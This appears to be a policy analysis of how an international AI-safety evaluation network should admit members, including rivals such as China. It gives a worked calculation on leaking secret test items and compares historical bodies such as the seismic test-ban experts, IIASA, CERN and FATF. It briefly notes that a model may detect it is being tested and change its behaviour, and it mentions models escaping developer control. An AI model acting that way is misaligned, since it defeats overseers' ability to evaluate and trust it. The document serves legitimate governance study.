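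Even there, the advantage may not last. Hassabis warned in July that open models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber abilities within 18 months. A bloc can mainly offer a head start, which it would have to renew with each generation of models.

Some Chinese developers want to shorten that head start. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read post that the most advanced AI should go to everyone "in an open and cheap way", and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post. Liu does not speak for China's government, whose draft export controls would make some technology harder to obtain abroad. If Beijing kept its best models at home, states outside the American bloc would have fewer alternatives, and the bloc's threat would regain some force.

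### Cooperating with China after forming a bloc

Most advocates of a bloc accept that its members will eventually need some cooperation from China. An AI-assisted epidemic or a model that escapes its developer's control would not stop at the bloc's borders. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes this objection to Amodei's coalition and proposes a UN process to verify what developers do. The proposal would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards. Amodei's third step partly answers the objection, but does not explain why China would cooperate with a coalition that was also trying to keep it behind.

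The early signs from China were poor. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source developers. Salib (2026), an American legal scholar, also argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would still use pressure, but to win a deal that binds both sides.

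Countries can share a test without putting any of them in second place. Founders who expect to approach China later could therefore keep the evaluation network separate from chip controls, with its own rules and staff, so that China could join without accepting the controls. But the network would then lose the reward that Amodei relies on, because it could no longer offer chips to states that behaved well or withhold them from those that did not. It could still withhold test items and results, but these matter much less to a government than chips do.

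## Weighing whether to admit one more state, with a worked calculation

Governments more often have to decide whether to admit one candidate to an existing network than choose between ten members and 193. They must judge whether admitting it would leave the members better off. Political scientists have studied this choice for trade deals, pollution treaties and military alliances since the 1990s. Their answers depend on a few assumptions, only some of which hold for an evaluation network.

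### Starting small

People usually worry that a wide agreement will be shallow, because reluctant states sign only if it requires little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) modelled this worry in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, simplifies the model to eleven states that share a body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest. The members vote on one limit for everybody, and the result is the limit the middle member prefers. That is state 6's preferred limit if all eleven join, and state 3's much stricter one if only the five strictest join.

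Downs and colleagues concluded that large agreements that start small tend to end up deeper than those that start large. This suggests founding the body with the keenest states and admitting the others as they become willing to accept its rules. But a strict limit for five states may not leave the water cleaner, since the other six can pollute as they like.

In the model, one rule binds every member equally. An evaluation network has some rules of that kind, such as the common protocol for a joint test, but each member can also share more with some members than with others.

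### When breadth costs no depth

Gilligan dropped the assumption of a single rule. In the new model, a randomly chosen state proposes which states to invite and a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the bargaining starts again. Once they all accept, members punish cheating by returning to their old pollution levels for a time. The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

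Under these rules, adding a reluctant state can make the others do more. Suppose four states would each choose to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would choose 2. If all five sign, the fifth cuts its emissions to 1.34 and total pollution is 2.18. If the four exclude it, total pollution is 3.47. The fifth state then emits 2, and the other four's combined emissions rise from about 0.84 to 1.47. The four gain less from an agreement without the fifth state, so the proposer can't ask as much of them.

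Gilligan acknowledges that the result has limits. The fifth state would prefer to stay outside while the others cut their pollution, and it signs only because, in the model, no agreement can go ahead without every invited state. The model also covers only benefits that reach everyone, like clean water. Gilligan expects the result to hold where members can keep the benefits to themselves, but did not model that case. The trade-off returns when the purpose of an agreement is to settle on one policy.

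The effect of admitting a new member to an evaluation network depends heavily on how documents circulate. If Britain can send a detailed hacking test to Japan without sending it to everyone, a new member that Britain distrusts need not reduce what Japan receives. If every document goes to every member, Britain will send only what it is willing to share with the member it trusts least. The network then has the single policy that Downs and colleagues assumed, and each doubtful admission makes it shallower. A network that expects to grow should therefore not circulate sensitive documents automatically.

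Later work mostly complicates the choice between breadth and depth. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue that depth has several dimensions, so a simple trade-off is probably misleading. For example, a network could have strict rules on how to report a score but very loose rules on which scores to share. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect the trade-off in a group's first trade agreement but not in follow-up agreements. If evaluation networks behave like trade agreements, which is far from certain, the theory supports starting with a small group more than it supports keeping the group small.

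### Entry conditions as a test of intentions

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, asked which problems lead states to restrict membership. They assumed that governments design institutions to serve their own interests, care enough about the future to cooperate, find negotiation costly and dislike risk. They offered three conjectures about membership, which they did not formally derive:

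1. Membership is more restrictive when members have stronger incentives to cheat.
2. It is more restrictive when states are unsure what the others want.
3. It is more inclusive when the main quarrel is over who gains most, because a larger group leaves more room for trades and makes any one rival's gain matter less.

They add that agreements on technical standards tend to be inclusive, since everyone benefits from wider use and nobody gains by defecting. This fits the Network's reporting templates and published methods well. Secret test items are closer to the first two conjectures, because a member could gain by quietly passing the items to its own developers, and the others may not know whether it intends to. Under the same theory, then, different parts of the Network's work should have different membership.

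The second conjecture rests on signalling. If joining is too burdensome for a state that means to cheat but not for one that means to cooperate, only the second kind will apply. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applied this idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Candidates had to meet standards before they could join, and their willingness to do so was evidence of their intentions. But as the title suggests, enlargement can also damage trust, because a state left outside may feel threatened by the larger group.

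A good entry condition for an evaluation network would test how a government handles evaluations. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) codes the Network as "values-gated" and gives it a breadth of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). A values condition mostly sorts states by facts everyone already knew, so it reveals little about whether a democracy's testing office can keep a secret.

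*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on things outsiders can check, including whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international body, whether the country has signed an agreement to share information about AI risks, and whether it has issued safety notices jointly with foreign institutions since 2024. These make useful minimum requirements. But a government could easily meet the first two, so they would do little to deter one that planned to misuse the tests. Letting foreign testers examine a domestic developer's unreleased model would be much harder for a government to do and would reveal far more.

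### Leaks and precision

The theory shows which considerations matter but not how large they are. A calculation can give a rough idea, though nobody has measured the inputs, so the values below are illustrative.

Suppose each member that holds a set of secret test items has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, and that leaks are independent. With n such members, the chance that none leaks it in a given year is 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n.

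Next, suppose that institutes testing the same model get scores with a standard deviation of 6 points, meaning that a score is typically about 6 points from the average. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average score is 6 divided by the square root of the number of institutes.

| Members that hold and run the test | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Error of the average score (points) |
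|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 3.46 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.90 |
| 11 | 20% | 1.81 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 193 | 98% | 0.43 |

Test items can't stay secret for long in a universal body. Even if more careful members each had only a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, 193 of them would have a 62% chance of at least one leak. To match the 18% of a ten-member network, each would have to reduce its chance to about 0.1%. Over three years, even the ten-member network would have a 45% chance of a leak. The middle column doesn't apply to published methods, since they aren't secret.

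Judging candidates one at a time can hide how much risk they add together. An eleventh member adds 1.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak, and each later member adds less, because the test items are increasingly likely to have leaked already. Together, though, these small increases raise the risk from 18% to 98%. Members that plan to enlarge the network in steps should therefore decide beforehand how many offices may hold a secret test, and keep to that number even when the next candidate seems harmless.

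#### Why precision is a weak reason

The eleventh institute reduces the error of the average by only 0.09 points. This is little gain for admitting a rival, and the real gain may be smaller still, because the formula assumes that the institutes' errors are independent. If they all use the same faulty method, averaging doesn't remove the error it causes. With a shared error of 3 points added to the example, the eleventh institute reduces the total error from 3.55 to 3.50, and adding more members could never bring it below 3.

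Shared errors can be large. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment that used one AI model to judge other models' answers and varied only the judge's instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing could move the rate by 20 percentage points.

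The example also assumes, optimistically, that all ten members run the same test. Only three did in the Network's pilot. A fourth team would have cut the error from 3.46 to 3.00, a more useful gain, but any of the other seven members could have provided that team. The Network also hasn't been producing many averages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025, and according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the joint exercise on AI agents was mainly about problems of method.

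A rival's testers could find a mistake that friendly institutes would all repeat, which is a better argument for admitting the rival than added precision. In the pilot, fixing one fault moved Singapore's mathematics score by more than 6 points, which no amount of averaging would have done. But a rival can find such mistakes without joining, as long as the test is published and somebody reads the rival's criticism.

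### What access to the candidate's models is worth

A candidate may provide access to models that would otherwise go untested. This is potentially a much larger benefit, because results for one developer's models are a poor guide to another's. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), safety scores against jailbreaks ranged from 0.09 to 0.99 across 41 models. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.37, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached 0.98 or 0.99. Even among the more capable models, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, so an institute could have inferred little about how well a model's safeguards worked from its capability alone.

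The network can test some models without admitting the state they come from. Anyone can download DeepSeek V3, so its score is a reason to test Chinese models but not to admit China. Admitting a state also does not always bring access to its models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that even a joint international safety project could struggle to get adequate access to models.

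A separate agreement with the candidate may also be enough. Thompson and Verdier compare the two approaches in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A multilateral agreement offers every state the same terms, however hard compliance is for it, so some states get more incentive than they need. Bilateral deals can fit each state but require more negotiation. The extra work is small for a single candidate with important models, so members should first ask whether a bilateral deal would get them the same access.

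### A procedure for deciding

Because the balance differs so much between a report template and a secret test, members should decide separately for each kind of thing they share, starting with the least sensitive. They can make each decision in five steps.

1. Estimate how much sharing it would raise the chance of testing the candidate's models, compared with downloading them or making a separate deal.
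2. Multiply that by the harm that such testing would be expected to avert in a year.
3. Estimate how much sharing would raise the chance of a leak, and multiply that by the cost of a leak.
4. Add the cost of slower decisions.
5. Share if the figure from step 2 is larger than the total from steps 3 and 4.

Members should share when a × H > q × L + D, where a is the added chance that the models are tested, H is the harm that testing would avert, q is the added chance of a leak, L is the harm from a leak, and D is the harm from delay.

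The benefit of sharing an item with a candidate should include only the extra access gained by sharing it. If a candidate would open its models in return for published methods and a seat at meetings, giving it secret items as well adds risk without gaining any more access. Published methods almost always pass the test, because L is zero and a state can read them without slowing anyone down.

#### A worked case

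Suppose ten members hold a set of secret hacking tasks, and a leak would do 100 units of harm, counting both the work of building and validating a replacement and any help the tasks give attackers. Suppose also that a dangerous ability would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody caught it in time, and that a year of testing the candidate's models has a 5% chance of catching one and leading to a fix. Full access would then avert 50 units of expected harm a year.

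The candidate keeps its models closed, and sharing the tasks with it would raise the chance of testing those models from 10% to 70%. That increase is worth 60% of 50, or 30 units. The members distrust the candidate and put its yearly chance of leaking at 20%, ten times that of each current member. Sharing would therefore raise the overall risk of a leak from 18.3% to 34.6%, or 16.3 points, for an expected loss of 16.3 units. Slower decisions would lose another 5 units. The benefit of 30 units exceeds the total loss of 21.3, so the members should share the tasks even though they distrust the candidate.

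The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Benefit | Cost | Share the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 21.3 | Yes |
| Anyone can download the models, so sharing adds only 5 points to the chance of testing them | 2.5 | 21.3 | No |
| The candidate is as careful as the other members | 30 | 6.6 | Yes |
| The candidate's chance of leaking is 40% | 30 | 37.7 | No |
| A leak costs 300 | 30 | 54.0 | No |
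| Delay costs 15 | 30 | 31.3 | No |
| Testing is half as likely to catch a danger | 15 | 21.3 | No |

The answer is easy to overturn. It becomes no if sharing adds less than 43 percentage points to the chance of testing the models, if the candidate's chance of leaking is above about 31%, or if a leak causes a loss of more than about 153 units. But trust matters less than one might expect. When anyone can download the models, the answer is no even for an ordinary, careful candidate, because the benefit of 2.5 is smaller than the loss of 6.6.

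On these figures, the Network should not send secret hacking tasks to a Chinese office while China's best models are free to download. It should reconsider if Beijing's proposed export controls made those models unavailable abroad and China offered real access in return. The right answer could change within a year or two, so waiting has some value.

Delay depends on the voting rules at least as much as on the number of members. A candidate with a veto could easily add 15 units of delay instead of 5, while one that could only dissent might add almost none. A small decision-making group can also include members from different blocs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty whose executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China, partly to keep it responsive. That treaty would have a very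 different purpose from a testing network, but the idea of a small group that includes both rivals still applies.

### What the calculation leaves out

A 2% or 20% chance of leaking describes carelessness better than intent. A government that joined to help its own companies would give them the test items on the first day, and the other members might never find out. This would do more harm than an ordinary leak, because the test would no longer work on that country's own models. If the members in the worked case put the chance of this at 50%, the benefit would fall from 30 to 15 and they should refuse. They could reduce the danger by writing new items for each round of testing, though that is expensive.

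The members' risks of a leak may also be linked. If all the members used one secure platform and kept no copies of their own, the risk would depend on the platform's security, not on the number of members. A break-in would expose everything at once, but a shared platform with a 2% risk would still be much safer than ten separate copies. It would also weaken the case against a large membership.

A state that is kept out can still steal the items. If its intelligence service had a 10% chance of getting them from outside, admitting it at 20% would add 8.2 points to the overall risk instead of 16.3. The members who most fear a rival's spies should therefore see less extra danger in admitting it, provided they fear theft and not what the rival would do with the items.

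The calculation also leaves out the risk that admitting China would lead the United States to leave. If the two countries' models were equally dangerous, losing access to American models could cancel out the benefit of gaining access to Chinese ones, and the harm from leaks and delay would remain. Members should therefore start by asking the United States what it would do.

The least certain input is the harm from a danger that nobody catches. If it were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the calculation would favor sharing the tasks in every row of the table, including the one where anyone can download the models. But people who expect AI-assisted attacks to be that destructive should probably also assign a higher harm to leaking material that helps attackers. If both figures rise tenfold, the members should again share when the models are closed and refuse when anyone can download them.

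## How earlier scientific and technical bodies dealt with rival states

Nobody has measured how often a rival's testing office would leak or how much it would contribute, but governments have put rival states in the same technical body before, and some of those bodies left decades of records. Five such bodies cover a wide range of designs: a group of seismologists who prepared to monitor a nuclear test ban, a research institute founded with members from both Cold War blocs, the particle physics laboratory CERN, the G7's task force on money laundering, and an arrangement among national measurement institutes.

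These cases are a selected group, since each body had to deal with rival states and lasted long enough to be written about. A joint body that collapsed in its first year would have left little to read. The cases therefore cannot show how often an open or bloc-anchored design succeeds. Participants also wrote much of the history, and they had reason to judge these bodies favorably. The cases are better evidence of how a particular rule worked and what happened to it in a crisis.

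### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so anyone monitoring a ban on such tests has to tell the two apart. American, Soviet and other experts first discussed how to do this in Geneva in July 1958. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, which would identify 90% of earthquakes equal in strength to a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side about 100. By 1959 the experts were disputing one another's data, theories and instruments, as an article in *Physics Today* recounts, and the network was never built.

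The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) was a later and more successful attempt. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that the work needed a standing group with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one on 22 July 1976. Any member of the conference could send experts, and other states could ask to take part. Console, who represented Italy in the group, lists 27 countries that attended at least one of the first four sessions, including both superpowers, both Germanys, India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union missed the first session but was attending within a year. China was attending by March 1986.

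Members exchanged two kinds of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, sent over the World Meteorological Organization's network for weather data. Level II was mainly the full recording, which at first a station would send only on request, for an event of particular interest. According to Romney, Huszar and colleagues (1986), in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, every participant could have all the data and would decide for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. The group therefore never had to vote on whether a member had cheated.

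#### Bargaining with the Soviet Union

*Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a once-confidential Canadian account, describes a week spent largely on data centres, which would collect the readings and work out where each event had happened. The Soviet delegate wanted one of them on Soviet soil. Several delegates answered that one centre was enough on scientific grounds, and the Dutch delegate added that a second would be a political requirement and so not the group's concern. The Soviets pointed to the weather network, which had main nodes in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The group eventually recommended more than one centre, to achieve "a reliability acceptable to all". This meant duplicating some work, which was a small drawback compared with the benefit of keeping the Soviet Union involved.

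The members also disagreed about when to run an experiment. Norway wanted results before the end of 1978, while the Soviet Union proposed waiting until a test ban was in force. The group put off the details. The Swedish expert also cut a sensitive passage on how estimates of an explosion's size differed between American and Soviet test sites. Basham thought the Swedes had decided not to press anything controversial while three-way talks on a test ban were under way.

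The first large test went ahead in 1984 without a treaty. Over two months, 75 stations in 37 countries sent Level I data to centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm. The American team also passed on readings from stations in countries such as Kenya, Pakistan and Zimbabwe, so a state could contribute without its own data centre.

The dispute about the treaty came back in 1986. Some delegations considered the group's work "organically linked" to progress on a ban, and others replied that such matters lay outside its technical responsibilities. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) sets out both views without naming the countries, then proposes dates for the next session. By that time the group had divided its detailed work among five study groups. Western and Soviet-bloc experts jointly led three of them, with a Canadian and an East German sharing the lead in one.

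#### What the group achieved

A second test in 1991 added full recordings. It ran for 42 days with 60 stations in 34 countries and had a fourth data centre, in Canberra. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' lists, and about 60% appeared in at least three. The centres had produced different lists from largely the same data, much as three AI safety institutes later got different mathematics scores from one model. The group left the explanation to further study.

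The group had kept its members together by avoiding controversy. As a result, after fifteen years it had not yet studied the hardest question, how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, although it described that topic in its report as crucial for governments monitoring a ban.

The third test ran from January 1995 to February 2000, with more than 50 countries and a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. Governments negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996, under a mandate to take the group's work into account (reproduced by the Acronym Institute). The prototype's software went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. The seismologists had made a ban much easier to monitor, but political and institutional obstacles were still keeping the treaty from entering into force when UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* appeared in 2009.

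### An institute founded through academies

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), just outside Vienna, uses mathematical models to study problems such as energy supply and pollution. President Lyndon Johnson proposed it in 1966 as one of several "bridge-building" measures towards the Soviet bloc. Twelve organisations signed its charter in London in 1972. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Japan, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to IIASA's *Science Diplomacy*. Formally the members were scientific organisations, such as the US National Academy of Sciences, and not states, although governments gave them money and political support.

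The institute's founders shared researchers and methods, and worked only on civilian problems common to rich economies, such as traffic, health care and the management of large enterprises. In 1970 the Soviet side hinted that the institute might have to be exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, reports that the Americans chose not to take the hint seriously and the Soviets chose not to pursue it. If the Soviets had insisted, the project could have become a dispute over restricted technology.

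The most difficult membership question was about East Germany, which the United States did not recognise and whose international status the Soviet Union wanted to raise. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, held the idea back in 1966 partly for this reason. The chief negotiators, McGeorge Bundy for the Americans and Jermen Gvishiani for the Soviets, both preferred to put off the question for as long as they could. Having scientific organisations as members probably helped, since working with an East German academy did not amount to recognising the East German government.

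Avoiding the question of East German participation did not always work. Britain arranged a preparatory meeting at the University of Sussex for June 1968 and invited West Germans but no East Germans. Its organiser had cleared with the West German foreign ministry that Gvishiani could bring an East German on the Soviet team, and hinted as much. At the last moment the Soviets, Poles and East Germans cancelled because of tensions over Berlin. The others met anyway and kept planning. Gvishiani soon signalled interest again, and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August had no evident effect on the talks. After Willy Brandt became West German chancellor in October 1969, the organisers waited for his government's consent to East German participation.

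In 1969 the negotiators also agreed orally that the council would have a Soviet chairman, the director would be American and the institute would be in Britain, though it was eventually set up in Austria. English became the only official language, at Gvishiani's suggestion.

#### The American withdrawal

The greatest strain on the institute came from the United States, which had proposed it. McDonald dates the withdrawal of White House support to 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the end of government funding to 1983. The American Academy, a private learned society, took over the American membership and raised private funds for it over the next decade, so American scientists could stay in the institute.

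The American government, a large funder that had withdrawn, set conditions for its return that let it influence the institute's agenda. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1989 that the institute deserved American support. According to a grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, the decision called for redirecting the institute's research towards American concerns, especially global environmental change. The institute's council adopted a ten-year plan in June 1991, and full government funding resumed in 1992.

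IIASA outlived the Cold War and now has researchers from more than 60 countries, according to *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*. Its effect on relations between the superpowers is harder to judge. McDonald, who worked there, calls the founding negotiations a success story but relies mainly on American documents. The case is good evidence that rivals can do civilian research together for decades, but weak evidence about research that either side would have considered sensitive.

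### CERN and Russia

Member states govern CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, through a council. CERN works with other countries through cooperation agreements, which normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives notice. About 17,000 researchers around the world take part in its experiments and data analysis, mostly from their own institutes. Russia had a cooperation agreement and was an observer, not a member, but its institutes had worked on the experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012.

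CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but its council moved slowly after that. In June it decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*, and said it would keep monitoring the situation. In spring 2023 the experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes in their author lists, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports. The council confirmed its decision that December. Cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November, the dates CERN (2023) had announced.

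Two months before CERN cut ties with Russia, The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia* (2024) reported that the decision would affect about 500 scientists. It applied to Russian institutions, not to Russ
ians employed elsewhere, so the roughly 90 who had moved to other laboratories could continue.

CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, which it regards as an international organisation. The two had already cut back their ties sharply in March 2022. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), each institution lost its observer status at the other, scientists lost their seats on the other side's committees, and the two cancelled their joint conferences. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that these measures remain in place and that JINR still participates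 in CERN's activities. The exception is controversial because a laboratory on Russian territory kept a form of access that Russia's own institutes had lost.

The fixed terms of the agreements made the separation orderly. The council could decline to renew them, so it did not have to find that Russia had broken a rule or vote to expel a member. Scientists had more than two years to finish their work or find another employer. An evaluation network could copy this by giving each outside partner an agreement with an end date. But it would have to limit what the partner received from the start, because a partner given two years' notice could use that time to copy files.

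### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. Russia became a member in 2003, according to Global Relay's *Global financial watchdog FATF suspends Russia's membership*, and China joined some years later. Of the five bodies, FATF is the clearest example of allies setting the rules first and admitting rivals afterwards, which is roughly the order that the theory of starting small recommends.

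Members of the Financial Action Task Force share standards and assessments. They evaluate how well a country applies the rules and put countries with serious weaknesses on public "grey" and "black" lists. Russia and China joined under the same standards as everyone else, so they had a voice in decisions as members, whereas rival states at CERN were partners outside the core.

On 24 February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) suspended Russia, the first member it had ever suspended. It argued that Russia's actions "unacceptably run counter to the FATF core principles" of promoting the security and integrity of the financial system, and violated members' commitment to international cooperation. These reasons concern the war far more than the supervision of Russian banks. A state can therefore lose its place in a technical body during a political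 crisis even if it meets the body's technical standards.

FATF suspended Russia's membership but still required it to apply the standards and pay its dues, as Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023) notes. A government has less reason to follow standards it can no longer help to write. A year later, Russia was still suspended, and FATF (2024) warned of its growing financial links with countries under FATF countermeasures, as well as ransomware and the financing of weapons proliferation. FATF also noted that many members were taking measures to protect themselves, so they evidently did not expect Russia's formal duties to be enough.

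Suspending Russia did not stop FATF's other work. The same plenary also adopted evaluations of Indonesia and Qatar and updated the grey list, according to Eurasian Group's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023). States well beyond FATF's founders follow its rules, partly because a place on its lists is costly. For example, a bank in a blacklisted country may lose business abroad. An evaluation network would find this hard to reproduce, because a developer whose government has left the network may lose nothing.

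### Measurement institutes and mutual recognition

A factory that exports scales needs foreign customers to trust its calibration certificates. Most countries have a national measurement institute that keeps reference standards for mass, length, time and other quantities. In 1999 these institutes agreed on a way to recognise one another's work. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) opened for signature by the institutes' directors on 14 October, under the authority of a long-standing treaty on units of measurement. The directors signed it rather than ministers, although the institutes represent their countries.

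BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* explains that the arrangement is open to the institutes of member states, to those of "Associate States and Economies" and to some invited international organisations. The word "economies" presumably allows for territories whose statehood is disputed. Institutes from 38 of the Metre Convention's 48 member states signed in 1999. By January 2021 the signatories came from 62 member states and 40 associates, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). The United States, China and Russia all take part.

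Members share the results of comparison exercises. Suppose several institutes measure the same metal weight and agree on a reference value of 1,000.0000 grams. One institute reports 1,000.0004 grams, and the uncertainty of the difference is 0.0006 grams. The difference is smaller than its uncertainty, so the result supports the institute's claim. If the uncertainty were only 0.0001 grams, the same difference would suggest that the institute had made an error or claimed more precision than it could deliver.

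Successful comparisons support the capabilities that an institute lists in a public database. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). Rivals need no special treatment under this system, because nobody has to judge a government's intentions before checking its measurement of a weight, and a poor result counts equally against an ally or an adversary.

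It is less clear than in the other cases how the arrangement would cope with a political rupture. It exists to remove technical barriers to trade, and exporters on both sides benefit from accepted certificates, so a government would hurt its own companies by leaving. Expelling a rival's institute would make that institute's measurements harder to check. These incentives are probably strong in peacetime, but trade sanctions could weaken them by removing the trade the certificates serve.

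The arrangement is the closest model for one part of an evaluation network's work, deciding whose results to believe. Members could ask a new testing office to run a public benchmark on an open-weight model and compare its score with theirs. Singapore's initial mathematics score in the Network's pilot would have failed such a comparison, and the teams found the cause together. But a comparison measures only competence, and a government that tests models very well could still give secret test items to its own developers.

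### Comparing the five

| Body | How it began | Rivals' place | Response to strain | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Open to all members of a disarmament conference | Experts on equal terms, with a data centre in Moscow | Postponed disputes and recorded both views | Tests that led to a working global monitoring system |
| IIASA | Twelve scientific organisations from East and West | Founders who shared the top positions | Private funds replaced American government money | Decades of joint civilian research |
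| CERN | European member states with outside partners | Russia was an observer with a renewable agreement | Let the agreement lapse but kept a reduced link with Dubna | Large experiments that continued after the break |
| FATF | The G7 | Full members, admitted later | Suspended Russia's membership but not its duties | Standards that apply far beyond the founders |
| Measurement arrangement | Institutes of 38 states | Members on the same technical terms | No comparable rupture | Certificates that foreign institutes accept |

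FATF began with a bloc and later widened its membership. CERN also had a core bloc, made up of European states, but kept Russia outside it. The other three bodies included rival states from the start or soon afterwards. All five lasted, so their survival does not favour either design, and the selection of cases would have left out bodies that failed anyway.

The designs differed more in how a crisis affected them. FATF and CERN each had a core of states that agreed enough about the war in Ukraine that they could suspend or end Russia's participation. Neither superpower could do this to the other in IIASA, and the American government withdrew its own support when it lost interest in the institute. A network founded jointly by Washington and Beijing could lose either government in the same way, and with it access to many of the most capable models. Members of a bloc-anchored network could more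 easily remove a newcomer, but they would be just as exposed if the United States left.

Links that did not run directly through a government survived the breaks. The American Academy kept the United States in IIASA, JINR kept some contact with CERN, and individual Russian physicists moved to other employers. Founders of an evaluation network could prepare for similar breaks by allowing universities or international bodies to take part in its least sensitive work. Such links are more limited than the ones they replace. None of them gave the absent government a say, and JINR's scientists no longer sat on CERN's committees.

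The bodies also produced things that members wanted for ordinary reasons, such as certificates for exporters and data for physicists. According to Console, the seismologists' bulletins markedly improved the products of an American and an international earthquake centre, a benefit that did not depend on anyone signing a test ban. An AI network might similarly produce a reliable multilingual test that a health ministry could use before buying a chatbot. If the network offered only reassurance between rivals, members would have less reason to keep it going when relations were bad.

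### Where the analogy with AI testing fails

Seismic data are hard to exploit. A Soviet scientist who received a Norwegian recording of an earthquake could not use it to build a better bomb, and seeing the data did not let any government change how the ground would behave in future. The group's large tests used mainly natural earthquakes, so members could practise on harmless material. A recording of a nuclear test could reveal something about the size of the explosion, and the Swedes cut material on size from their draft. Even so, the data kept their value after everyone had seen them. Developers can spoil an AI test item by training on it, and attackers may be able to use it. The seismologists' rule of giving every participant all the data would therefore suit public benchmarks but ruin secret ones.

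The same difference makes suspension less useful. When FATF suspended Russia, Russia took away little more than knowledge of published standards. A member suspended from an evaluation network would leave with every test item and elicitation method it had received, and the other members could not take them back, only write new tests. They would therefore have to be more careful about what they share with a new member than FATF had to be.

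An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders, so foreign stations can record it without the testing government's permission. A government could try to muffle a test, and experts already knew in the 1960s that this made small explosions hard to detect, but foreign stations would still record a large one. A closed AI model emits no such signal, so an outside institute has nothing to measure unless the developer grants access. Open-weight models are closer to explosions because anyone can examine them, though a model, unlike an explosion, may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

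Governments or publicly funded institutes ran most of what mattered in the scientific cases, whereas companies hold most of the leading AI models. The Soviet delegate of 1977 was satisfied with data centres "under the complete control of the State within which they are located". No democratic government, including the American one, has that kind of control over its AI developers. When the American institute tests an unreleased model, it relies largely on agreements with the company. A government that promised a rival access to such a model might have to persuade the company or pass a law, and the company would worry about its own secrets as well as the country's. FATF is a partial exception among the earlier bodies, because private banks have to carry out much of what it asks. Its members therefore wrote the standards into national law, which took a long time.

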